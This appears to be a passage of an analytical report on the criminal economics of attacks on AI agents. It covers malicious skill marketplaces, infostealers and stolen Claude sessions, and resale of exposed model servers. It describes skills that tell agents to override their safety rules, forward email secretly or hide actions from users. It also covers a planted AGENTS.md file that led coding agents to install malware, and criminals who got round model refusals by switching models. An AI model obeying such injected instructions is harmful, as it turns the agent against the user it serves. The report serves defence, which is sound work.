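| Surviving forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Fake PC version of the game GTA VI, and copies of it | 51 |
| Real projects that the attackers altered | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

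A fork is a copy of a project under another GitHub account, and it stays up when the original disappears. GitHub no longer hosts the account that published the first fake skills, but the 413 forks still carry the malware. Some of the forks may belong to ordinary users who liked the tool, and others to bots. Bots made 50 copies of the fake game, according to ThreatRoundup. Whoever made them, the forks cost the attackers little or nothing, and anyone removing the malware has to deal with 413 accounts instead of one.

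So 487 mainly measures how much cleanup remains, and is a poor measure of how many skills the attackers made or how many people they infected. The attackers may also have inflated the popularity of their repositories. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") in total, and AIR Security suspects that many were fake.

The 20 real projects all belonged to one developer. The attackers used a stolen GitHub token, a string that works like a password, to add the kit to them, including to a programming tutorial with 3,300 stars. They also added an automated job that sent the projects' secrets to a Telegram chat, which gave them a chance to steal more credentials. The real audience of an established project is hard to manufacture, so a developer's token can be worth more to a skill factory than to a thief who wants to sell it quickly.

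The fake game and desktop apps show that the attackers were trying their kit for infecting Windows machines on whichever audience looked promising, not only on people who install skills. This spread the kit's fixed cost over several kinds of bait. The FakeGit operation did the same on a larger scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports that it had about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers in a wave that peaked in April. Downloads across all the repositories exceeded 14 million, but that total is little help in estimating how many agent users were affected.

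Those 800 repositories appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues of AI tools. Many such sites build their listings by crawling GitHub, as both registries in Liu and colleagues' study did, so an attacker who puts a repository on GitHub may get listings elsewhere without submitting anything. A publishing fee could not raise *c* on these sites unless they first stopped listing projects automatically.

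### How common malicious skills are

In the first half of 2026, the antivirus company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills and flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The malicious skills amount to about 1 in 300, roughly twice the rate of 1 in 600 that Liu and colleagues found.

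| Who counted | Skills | Suspicious | Malicious | Malicious share of suspicious skills | Malicious share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | about 25,000 (2.8%) | over 3,000 | 12% | 0.33% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 359 (0.27%) | 131 | 36% | 0.10% |

Liu and colleagues had proportionally more suspects than ESET, so the gap comes from how each handled them. Liu and colleagues kept a skill only if it misbehaved during their short test and both reviewers judged the abuse intentional. ESET counted the 3,000 skills it flagged, which is a looser standard if it did not also run them. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to flag a skill only when it was very confident, and they excluded 121 skills on which their reviewers disagreed. Including those would raise their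 rate to 0.19%.

Liu and colleagues' paper includes a figure that would imply a far higher rate, but the figure is probably a mistake or reflects a very broad use of the word "dormant". They reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 suspects that they had not confirmed and classed 93% of that sample as dormant malware. If the same share held for all 4,130, the collection would contain about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4% of the total. But they also write that most of the unconfirmed skills that behaved suspiciously in the tests were harmless tools, such as password managers. It would be strange if nearly all the suspects that did nothing suspicious were malware.

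Liu and colleagues missed ClawHavoc because they collected their skills in January 2026 from two registries that did not include ClawHub. If ESET's collection included the roughly 575 to 1,184 malicious listings that researchers counted on ClawHub, those listings would make up a fifth to two-fifths of its 3,000 malicious skills. Without them, ESET's rate would be between 0.20% and 0.27%, close to Liu and colleagues' figure given how different the methods were.

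A single factory can change these rates substantially. Removing smp_170's 85 skills lowers the rate in Liu and colleagues' collection from 0.16% to 0.07%. The effect is much greater on a small marketplace during a flood of uploads, which is why Koi found a rate of 12% on ClawHub. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender's estimate of about 17% for OpenClaw skills in the platform's first few weeks.

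These rates also don't account for how popular each listing is. Hightower6eu's 354 skills add 59 times as much to such a rate as the six Paperclip clones do, but the clones had about 240 times as many recorded installs.

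## Criminal use of prompt injection against agents

A skill is mostly text that an AI model reads and follows, so criminals can write one that turns the model against its user, but few do. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, only 12 targeted the agent's own goals or instructions, and most of the others used the agent to get ordinary malware onto a computer. This is partly because instructions fail more often than code, but probably more because criminals already know how to sell what ordinary malware steals.

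### How often instructions fail

Guo and colleagues measured the failure rate by making malicious skills. A language model modified not to refuse wrote 3,757 of them and rewrote each failed skill up to three times. They ran every skill in a sealed container, where a coding agent received a harmless request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. A skill passed if at least one of its intended effects occurred.

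A lower pass rate reduces *s*, the share of installs that yield something the attacker can sell. The last column of the table applies the pass rates to the invented campaign from the first section, assuming that campaign takes 5.5 days to break even when it attacks through code.

| Where the attack was | Skills that passed | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| In code | 94.5% | 5.5 days |
| Split between code and instructions | 91.9% | 5.7 days |
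| In instructions (all types) | 75.8% | 6.9 days |
| In instructions, as a few sentences in a normal skill | 74.3% | 7.0 days |
| In instructions, as concealed text | 62.5% | 8.3 days |

Attacks through instructions would therefore bring in about 20% less than attacks through code, and concealed ones about a third less. The real gap is larger, because an instruction-only skill also passed if the agent noticed the trick and refused. The researchers counted these cases because they wanted examples that a good detector should flag. An attacker earns nothing from a refusal, so the rate that matters for profit is below 75.8%, possibly far below.

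The pass rate also depends on what the instructions ask for. Instructions to do what malware does, such as copying files or installing a program, passed 88.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for instructions to change the agent's role, goals or answers.

The one advantage of instructions is that scanners miss them more often. AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent tool that uses a language model, caught 99.2% of the code attacks in the same benchmark but only 74.8% of the instruction attacks. If a marketplace deleted everything the tool flagged, instruction attacks would survive about 30 times as often as code attacks, which would easily outweigh a 20% loss of income. But the tool also flagged 620 of 4,000 harmless skills, so a marketplace would struggle to delete skills based on its flags alone. The marketplaces that criminals flooded in early 2026 also checked very little, so attackers had no need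 to give up code.

### What a manipulated agent is worth

Even if instructions worked only half the time, the hypothetical campaign would break even in 10.4 days. Unreliability is a handicap, but it hardly explains why so few of the real skills tried to manipulate the agent. The value of the result explains more, because a criminal who steals browser data can rent the malware and sell the data on existing markets, while one who changes an agent's goals has to work out how to make money from it. Two of the 12 skills tried to make the agent serve something called Project Exodus, collect other agents' instructions and spread to those agents, and it is hard to see who would pay for that.

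Liu and colleagues found a larger minority. Of their 157 malicious skills, 16 told the agent to override its instructions or safety rules but did not download an outside script. The researchers call these "agent hijackers". Another 110 downloaded scripts without the override, 8 did both and 23 did neither. Hijackers are only 10% of the total partly because the factory made 85 of the skills, and at least 83 of those downloaded scripts. Without the factory's skills, hijackers would be 14 to 16 of the remaining 72, or about a fifth.

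One hijacker was an email skill that told the agent to copy messages to the attacker's address without asking or telling the user. Another worked with the chat service Slack and told the agent not to use its function for asking the user questions. A third posed as a tool for making the AI more truthful.

The email skill would cost its author almost nothing. It needs a mailbox but no rented malware or command server, so *F* is close to zero. Criminals already use stolen business email for payment fraud. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that runs up to 5,000 of a victim's emails through language models to find account numbers, wire amounts and payment deadlines, then drafts fraudulent payment requests. An attacker who wants email could reasonably prefer the hijacked agent to an infostealer.

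### Malicious text that carries code

Another finding by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this. Of the 632 harmful items they labelled in the 157 skills, 532 (84.2%) were in the SKILL.md instruction files and only 8.5% were in scripts. They conclude that code scanners miss the main attack surface, and a reader could easily conclude that most attackers manipulate the model.

The counts by technique don't support the second conclusion. Only 209 of the 632 items were manipulative instructions, such as overriding the agent's rules or hiding something from the user, so at least 323 of the items in SKILL.md were something else. The most common technique, with 159 cases, was downloading and running an outside script. A command for that fits on one line of a text file, and the agent runs it. Much of the manipulation helped by keeping the agent from alerting the user while the code ran.

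The 84.2% also partly reflects how one publisher, the factory, wrote its skills, since it accounted for 370 of the 632 items. Liu and colleagues are right that a scanner that reads only scripts would miss most of these items, but they are largely ordinary malware delivered in an instruction file.

### Files that coding agents trust

Attacks through the files that a coding agent loads when it starts work in a folder fall between ordinary malware and pure manipulation. Some of these files contain instructions, such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. Others contain settings, which can specify commands to run automatically or the server that receives the agent's requests. An attacker who controls the settings often doesn't need to manipulate the model.

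*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes several such files that people had submitted to Google's VirusTotal. One, part of a supposed coding challenge, made the programmer's editor download and run hidden code. It resembled campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that send fake technical tests to IT professionals. Antivirus engines missed the file for several days. A malicious skill with instructions for the agent to send off API keys as "maintenance" without mentioning it went undetected for nearly two months.

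Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra also present two settings files, each of which redirected Claude Code from Anthropic to an unknown company's server, which could then read every prompt and piece of source code sent to it. They treat these as hijacking, but the files may have belonged to willing customers. Each contained an API key for the new server, one server's address ended in ".cheap", and the company behind the other took payment only in cryptocurrency. Someone buying discounted access to Claude would need a file like this. The buyer might still be robbed, but would have installed the file on purpose.

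There is better evidence that criminals want this kind of control. Liu and colleagues confirmed that one skill sent all of the agent's requests through an attacker's server, and Guo and colleagues found another that changed the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. Check Point Research also found flaws in Claude Code that could let a malicious project run commands or expose API keys before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The developers have since patched these flaws, and the digest reports no criminal use of them.

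The most discussed case came in October 2026. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the package as a tool to set up before starting work.

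Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, says that attackers are dropping these files "from the web". Its evidence of criminal activity is one file on one customer's computer, and its researchers don't know how the file got there. They demonstrated that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, and that an agent started in that folder may obey it.

In the demonstration, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the planted command in more than 90% of attempts, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code ran it about half the time, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (2026). The attacker still has to find people who start an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security says about half its customers do so, but its customers are companies, and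 a company may count if one employee did it once. VPNLab.io reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there but doesn't give the total number of sessions. The user's remedy is also free. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) advises never starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control.

Here too, the attacker used the model only to deliver the package. It came from a campaign that had gone largely unnoticed for about two years, so the only new thing the attacker needed was a text file.

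### Hidden instructions on web pages

Agents also read web pages, and anyone can put instructions for them on a page, often invisibly. Three large searches in 2026 found plenty of such text but little evidence of theft.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 285 sites, about one site in 87,000. The sites' own operators had placed about 81% of the injections. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of these. The most common template is an instruction to the AI to return random numbers. Thousands of other injections are meant to protect content from AI crawlers or detect bots, and roughly 1,500 are meant to improve somebody's reputation.

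Google searched monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion web pages for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI away. The few injections aimed at stealing data were crude, and some looked like experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many pages contained them, and that much growth from a very small number means little. The search also left out most social media.

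Unit 42 concluded in March 2026 that criminals were using such injections in attacks. Its cases include pages with instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 by PayPal. But Unit 42 rates severity by what an injection is meant to do, whether or not any agent obeyed. Data destruction, which earns the attacker nothing, made up 14.2% of what it found. The categories with an obvious profit motive (scam approval, search manipulation and unauthorised payments) add up to about 24%. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also lists attempts at financial fraud and API-key theft on live sites.

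The most businesslike of these cases is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The scammer already had a product and a payment page, so the injection only had to get the advertisement past one check. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against a real ad-checking system. Still, the extra attempts cost almost nothing, and a scammer can keep submitting new versions.

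Most injections fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injected instructions. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The models would presumably comply less often with an instruction to send money.

### Payment rights against rented malware

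Those rates allow a rough estimate of what the $5,000 PayPal page could earn. Suppose that one visiting agent in 1,000 can make payments, that 0.2% to 1.1% of those obey, and that every payment goes through. The page would earn 1 to 5.5 cents per agent visit, and probably few agents visit it. If one agent in ten could pay, the same page would earn $1 to $5.50 per visit with no improvement in the attack. This is the best reason to expect prompt injection to grow. Google also expects it to grow, because agents are becoming more capable and attackers are automating their work.

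A permanent fix is also unlikely. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a problem that can't be solved once and left alone. But if defenders keep retraining models, attackers must keep rewriting their instructions, while a script that copies files from standard locations works whichever model the agent runs on.

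Spending limits considerably weaken the case for growth. If the agents in the example could spend at most $50 without asking, the page would again earn between 1 and 5.5 cents per visit, even if one agent in ten could pay. The thief would also have to move the money on before the payment company reversed the transfer, a problem that doesn't arise with a stolen crypto wallet. For now, a criminal who can rent an infostealer for $500 to $1,000 a month has little reason to prefer a web page that most agents ignore.

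An infostealer in a sandbox finds no browser cookies or wallets, but the agent keeps whatever access to email or payments it needs for its work. A criminal who wants to profit from such an agent has to manipulate the model. If users adopt sandboxes faster than spending limits and confirmation prompts, prompt injection could become more profitable than infostealers, even at a low success rate.

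## The infostealer trade and the market for stolen agent accounts

The criminal who tricks someone into running an infostealer usually didn't write it and may never use the data it steals. A developer rents out the malware, the renter or a hired distributor gets it onto people's machines, and a seller offers the stolen data to buyers who want particular accounts. Criminals call the data from one infected machine a log.

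Suppose a programmer is logged in to Claude in a browser, keeps an API key in a settings file and decides to try OpenClaw. Researchers have separately documented most of the steps that take such an account from infection to buyer, but nobody has published the full path of a single account.

### What the renter pays

Rents for Windows infostealers in 2025 and 2026 start at about $250 a month. Cyberoo, an Italian security company, lists that as the starting price of LummaC2. SecurityWeek's *Venom Stealer Raises Stakes With Continuous Credential Harvesting* reports that Venom Stealer costs $250 a month or $1,800 for life. SecurityWeek's *OnyxC2 Stealer Offers Cybercriminals Enterprise-Grade Theft for $250 a Month* reports that OnyxC2 also has a $500 premium version and puts these prices at the higher end of the market.

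Mac malware costs more. Atomic Stealer, which the ClawHavoc skills installed, already rented for $1,000 a month in 2023. The price included a web panel for managing victims, an installer, a tool for cracking crypto wallets and delivery of the logs by Telegram, according to Security Affairs' *Atomic macOS Stealer is advertised on Telegram for $1,000 per month*. Red Hot Cyber gives the same price in an article on a later version that keeps control of the Mac after a restart.

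The developer also takes on some of the renter's risk. Paganini (2026) reports in *OnyxC2 Malware-as-a-Service Offers Enterprise-Grade Data Theft* that OnyxC2's developers refund customers if antivirus software detects their copy, and that they sell the source code for $6,000, the same as two years' standard rent.

Recorded Future's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) followed customers of the infostealer Lumma (also called LummaC2) for a year and found that they also paid for VPNs, proxies, browsers that disguise the user's device, and hosting from companies that advertise that they ignore complaints. Several rented Vidar or StealC at the same time, probably so that losing one infostealer wouldn't stop their work.

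Many also pay for crypting, which means repackaging malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studies this business on the Russian-language forum exploit.in. Services there range from cheap Telegram bots that charge per file to custom development, and some sellers are hired on a salary. The market depends on a small core of well-connected members, and it uses escrow and security deposits to protect buyers from being cheated. A renter can therefore buy almost every technical skill the crime requires, but still has to find the victims.

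### What the distributor keeps

Some operators charge no rent and instead take a share of the proceeds. Boyton and Sancho's *From Stealers to Systems* describes several such programmes, in which distributors keep 70% to 80%. One programme, the CLR Team, offered 85% in October 2025. Its distributors got the malware, a download page, crypting and, if they did well, help with search rankings. To join, they only had to answer a Telegram bot's questions about their experience and satisfy an administrator.

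The CLR Team had more than 150 users and collected over 30,000 logs in six months, or about 200 logs per user. A distributor who rented malware at $250 a month would pay $1,500 over that period, or $7.50 per log. Giving up 15% of the income costs less than renting unless the 200 logs bring in more than $10,000, or $50 each, and it costs nothing if the campaign earns nothing.

Users varied widely around the average, however. About 5% of them worked in bursts that infected more than 200 machines in under three days, and a distributor who can do that repeatedly is probably better off renting.

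The distributors didn't depend on any one developer either. After a police operation disrupted Lumma, the CLR Team put Rhadamanthys in its panel instead.

### The fake OpenClaw installers

The programmer looking for OpenClaw could have come across one of these distributors. Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a close copy of the official site, found on 2 March 2026 on a domain registered a month earlier. The real site shows a one-line installation command, but the copy had a "Download OpenClaw" button that led to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. That command installed StealC, using the same ClickFix trick as ClawHavoc.

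This copy of StealC carried the label "guugle2". Renters label each version of their malware, and the control panel records which label each infection came from. A renter who uses a different label for each lure can therefore see which one works and stop paying for the others. The fake site had changed since early February, when it showed the malicious command directly on the front page. It isn't clear whether infection counts prompted the change, but the operators could have compared the two versions. In the profit model, they could measure installs (*r*) and the share that yield something (*s*) separately for each lure.

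In *UNO reverse card*, Novick (2026), a researcher at the security company CyberArk, describes finding a flaw in StealC's control panel and using it to watch a renter whose labels included "YouTube", "YouTube2" and "YouTubeNew". This renter, apparently one person working alone, had more than 5,000 logs containing over 390,000 passwords. If the rent was $250 a month for six months, which is a guess, each log cost about 30 cents.

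The customer had also set the panel to highlight stolen logins for YouTube's site for video creators. Novick thinks the customer wanted to take over old channels with real subscribers and use them to advertise more malware.

Attackers may also pay for advertising. Intel 471 found a fake agent called Clearl AI, whose advertisement on X had more than a million views in about a week. Its Mac version installed Atomic Stealer. If X charged $2 per thousand views and one viewer in 10,000 installed the program (both guesses), the ad would have cost $2,000 for 100 machines. Adding a month's rent for the malware brings the total to about $30 a machine, far more than it costs to publish a malicious skill on a free marketplace.

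Distributors have also imitated other agents. EclecticIQ found that search engines ranked a fake installation page for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, above the real one. From January to May 2026, Kaspersky detected more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI agents and services, according to Business Recorder's *Kaspersky detects over 92,000 malware attacks disguised as AI services* (2026). Some of those were only unwanted programs.

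*Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) grouped 53,896 logs from June to August 2025 by what the victims thought they were downloading, and identified 177 campaigns. Campaigns that posed as software collected over 60% of their infections in the first ten days, while those aimed at gamers grew more intense the longer they lasted. The data cover only about two months, which cuts long campaigns short and may exaggerate the early share. But Boyton and Sancho found a similar pattern, with 77% of CLR Team users running campaigns of 4 to 14 days. Removing a fake installer after two weeks is therefore probably too late to protect most of its victims.

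### What an agent adds to a log

StealC would take the programmer's browser passwords and cookies, as it would anyone's. If the programmer had an agent installed, StealC could also take API keys stored in plain text, the agent's memory of past work, and the settings that connect it to email, code and other services. Infostealers don't need special features to collect this data. Intel 471 cites a case from February 2026 in which Vidar copied a victim's OpenClaw files because its broad search for sensitive folders included the one named .openclaw.

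KELA's *2026 AI Threat Landscape Report* (2026) describes infostealers collecting memory files, prompt libraries and chat histories. A memory file may name the victim's employer, current projects and the systems the agent can reach, which would show a buyer where to look next. How much a buyer would pay for this information is unknown.

The browser's session cookie for Claude is easier to value, because a copy of it opens the account without a password or second-factor code. A copied cookie also works on accounts protected by passkeys, which replace the password with a key that stays on the user's device. Boyton and Sancho argue that passkeys and two-factor checks have lowered the price of stolen passwords and pushed thieves towards stealing sessions.

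Okta, which sells login security, counted these tokens in a batch of logs from 5,871 machines. A seller released the logs free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The table shows four of the providers.

| Provider | Login tokens | Still valid on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

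Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens only because the same Google login covers Gmail, Gemini and Google's other services. Anthropic's tokens turned up on 7% of the machines, and fewer than a third of those tokens still worked. OpenAI uses a different kind of token, and Okta found 2,937 of that kind, most of them OpenAI's.

Working API keys for AI services were much rarer. Okta found 24, or one for every 245 machines. Many of the victims were probably ordinary computer users, such as the one who downloaded a fake copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. People who fall for a fake OpenClaw installer are much more likely to have a key on their machine. If one in ten had one, keys would be about 25 times as common in their logs as in Okta's batch.

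KELA, which sells monitoring of criminal markets, reports more than 49,700 active session cookies for AI platforms on dark-web markets and over 1 million machines infected in 2026 by about the middle of the year. Both figures come from the company's own collection of market listings and infostealer logs. The cookie figure counts what KELA saw for sale, so it is weak evidence of how many cookies anyone bought or used.

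Okta's batch provides a rough check on KELA's figure of 49,700. At the batch's rates, a million infected machines would hold about 28,000 valid Anthropic tokens, so KELA's figure is plausible for a few AI companies. The same machines would also hold about 1.6 million valid Google tokens, so KELA evidently left out ordinary Google logins.

The count of infected machines is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials* reports that KELA found about 3.9 million in 2025. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* reports that Flashpoint, a competitor, counted 11.1 million for the same year. Each company sees only the channels it monitors, and they may handle reposted logs differently. KELA's figure is best read as a minimum.

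### Sellers and buyers of logs

The renter can use the programmer's log, sell it, or both. Markets such as Russian Market and 2easy let buyers search for logs with particular contents. Other sellers use Telegram, where they give some logs away to attract weekly or monthly subscribers. Okta shows a tool that searches a collection of logs and extracts session tokens for the AI services its user selects.

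Boyton and Sancho report that a glut of logs has driven prices down, but they don't give a price per log. As a rough estimate, a small seller with 200 logs, the CLR Team's average, would need $7.50 from each to cover the rent, before paying for crypting and hosting. Subscriptions complicate this estimate because the seller earns from the same log many times, while subscribers compete to use it first.

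Buyers tend to specialise. Digitpatrox's *AMOS infostealer targets macOS through a popular AI app*, an article by the monitoring company Flare, includes an advertisement from a Russian-speaking crypto thief who wanted Atomic Stealer logs. Flare argues that developers and log buyers change their methods little, while distributors do most of the innovating. This fits the OpenClaw cases, in which new lures delivered malware that had been on the market for years.

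In late August 2026 Anthropic began signing out users whose login sessions an attacker had stolen. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, quotes the company's list of the malware involved: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a few Macs. Anthropic also removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges, so it bore some of the cost of the theft.

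*Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the attacker had been using up allowances that the victims had paid for. A thief can also resell that access or exploit a card saved to the account. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes thieves using a $600 "gift" loophole and advises users to delete stored cards.

Anthropic had no reason to think that the malware came through Claude, and one victim traced the infection to a pirated game. Stolen agent accounts may therefore come mostly from the general infostealer trade, while malicious skills and fake installers may add a smaller number of more valuable logs.

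### Sorting the victims

A seller with thousands of logs has to work out which ones are valuable. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's research group, describes a new infostealer, VOLTA, that uses AI models for part of this work. VOLTA first steals the usual passwords, cookies and wallets, then assembles a file on the victim, including employer, home address and probable birth year. It uses the stolen sessions to add to the file, for example by searching the victim's Gmail for receipts that confirm the address.

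VOLTA sends the file to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It instructs the model to act as an intelligence analyst, rank the victim's valuables by how well they can be turned into money, and assess the victim's security habits. The default model is Claude Opus 4.6. If the answer contains a phrase such as "I can't", VOLTA tries Kimi K2 and then Gemini 2.5 Flash.

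*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why sorting matters so much. An email about a West African fortune costs almost nothing to send, but each reply commits the scammer to a long exchange. Many people who would answer a believable story would back out before paying. A far-fetched story puts them off at the start, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible.

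Herley describes this as a classification problem. There are *N* possible targets, and a share *d* of them are viable, meaning that an attack on them pays off. Each viable target brings a net gain of *G*, and each attack on anyone else loses *C*. The attacker goes after a share *tp* of the viable targets and a share *fp* of the rest:

Expected return = N(d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)

An attacker who goes after everyone has a true positive rate (*tp*) and a false positive rate (*fp*) of 1, and makes money only if *d*, the share of targets that are viable, is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of a failure. If 1% of targets are viable, G must be more than 99 times C.

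In an invented example, a criminal has 1,000 logs, and ten of them each contain something worth $51. Checking a log by hand takes a few minutes, which the criminal values at $1. Checking all of them costs $1,000 and brings in $510, so checking by hand is only worthwhile if at least one log in 51 is good. If an AI model can check a log for 10 cents, the total cost is $100 and the profit is $410. The criminal now breaks even with one good log in 510, so many collections that weren't worth opening become worth buying. A criminal who runs the model on a stolen account doesn't pay the 10 cents.

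Better sorting also helps when a person still has to do the expensive part, such as talking to the victim or moving the money. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, one target in ten is viable, and the attacker's score ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy then reaches 82% of the viable targets. If only one in a hundred is viable, it reaches 34%, but raising the score's accuracy to 99% brings that back to 82%. The glut of logs probably lowers *d*, the share of targets that are viable, because many logs contain nothing a buyer wants, but a good sorter can make up for that.

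Criminals could already sort victims cheaply before AI, so the gain is smaller than the invented example suggests. StealC's panel highlights logins for chosen sites at no extra cost, and a simple script can check a wallet's balance. VOLTA's models can also assess messier evidence, for example to judge whether the victim's employer makes an account worth more. A fake OpenClaw installer also sorts its victims, much as the Nigerian email does, because few people without an interest in agents will run it.

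Herley suggests that defenders could exploit the same problem by giving attackers more false positives. Fake API keys would barely slow a thief who can test a key in a second. Decoys that take longer to detect, such as a plausible company account with nothing valuable behind it, should waste more of the thief's time, unless a model does the checking too.

### Other jobs that criminals give to AI

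In August 2026 Cisco Talos published a study of prompts that criminals and other hackers had typed into AI tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep records on the machines where they run, and Talos collected these records from machines the hackers had used. Some of the hackers were probably legitimate security testers. The criminals used AI to write malicious code and to run larger operations than they could have managed alone.

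One Russian-speaking fraudster was building a chatbot to persuade people to hand over their cryptocurrency, and had instructed it never to reveal that it was an AI. In Herley's terms, a chatbot lowers *C*, the cost of handling each reply from someone who never sends money. The scammer then has less need to put off skeptics with an implausible story, and can tell a believable one to many more people.

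Another operator, working in French, used AI to build a tool that steals credentials from websites with a known flaw in React Server Components, a common web technology. A fast scanner first narrowed a large list of addresses, and a slower program broke into the sites that looked vulnerable. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the operator collected material from 54. Other modules checked cryptocurrency balances and extracted logins for bulk-mail services, 138 of which worked. The cheap scanner made it affordable to attack the list even though only about one host in 170 yielded anything.

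Model refusals didn't stop many of these people. Often, claiming to own the target was enough to get a model to help. When models refused a Spanish-speaking operator who had set up an OpenClaw agent as "Alex, a black-hat pentester", the operator switched to a model without such limits. The agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users from a Telegram app. The refusals delayed the operator, and they would matter more if unrestricted models were hard to get.

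Skill still made a large difference. One user relied on AI to build and run a bulk-mail system, but its messages failed a basic authenticity check day after day until Gmail began to limit them. The user kept asking the model to repair faults caused by the model's earlier changes. Another had an AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Talos could study only people who carelessly left their records behind, so more capable criminals are probably missing from the collection.

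## The resale of stolen access to AI models

Every request to an AI model costs somebody money, either in fees to the company that runs it or in electricity and hardware. In LLMjacking, a criminal sends requests at someone else's expense or sells others the ability to do so. LLM stands for large language model, and the term is modeled on cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

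Some thieves start with a stolen API key, perhaps from an infostealer log or from code that a developer published by mistake. Others look for servers that accept requests from anyone. Companies and hobbyists run freely downloadable models on their own machines with programs such as Ollama, and strangers can use these machines if they are on the internet without a password. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. When strangers use these servers, the owners lose electricity and computing time. An exposed gateway can cost its owner far more, because it passes requests on to the company's paid accounts with firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and strangers can run up a large bill.

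### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The best-documented supply chain is the one reported by Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Its researchers set up honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do, and disguised them as badly configured AI servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes the activity they recorded in December 2025 and January 2026 and traces part of it to an online shop called silver.inc.

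Someone first has to find the open servers. Cohen and Fogel describe a network of scanning bots, as well as Shodan and Censys, which are ordinary search engines for machines connected to the internet. The shop's tests followed public scans by two to eight hours on average, so its operator either reads the public results or runs a separate scanner. Reading the public results would cost almost nothing and require no criminal partner.

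A machine linked to silver.inc then tested the servers that had been found. It tried dummy keys such as "sk-test-1234", requested a list of each server's models and checked the quality of the answers. Silver.inc sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, took PayPal and cryptocurrency, and rented its own servers in the Netherlands from a host with thousands of abuse reports.

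Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to someone using the alias Hecker, mainly because the shop's administration page greeted visitors with that name. This ties the alias to the shop but doesn't identify a person. They also point to internet settings that silver.inc shares with another service, including its Cloudflare nameservers. The shared nameservers are weak evidence because Cloudflare assigns the same ones to many customers.

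The evidence covers the testing and the shop, but not the sale of access from any particular server. An Ollama server can supply only the models installed on it, so a shop that sells access to 30 providers needs other sources, such as gateways, stolen keys or cheaply obtained accounts. How much of silver.inc's stock came from exposed servers is unknown.

Pillar's count of 35,000 attack sessions is a poor measure of the shop's size. Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to several groups, and by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers. A session also need not involve theft. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), from the fraud-detection company Vectoral, reports on 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three-quarters of the requests only checked which models a server had or whether it was working,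 and only about 6% of the 11,312 addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

Many of those who did were testing the access. The most common test was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with different numbers each time so that a decoy with canned answers would fail. One client asked 6,408 times for the product of 17 and 19. A script can run such tests for almost nothing, so the shop's fixed costs were probably small. If silver.inc spent $300 a month on hosting and everything else (a guess), then at half price it would break even once its customers had used $600 worth of access in a month.

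### Storm-2139

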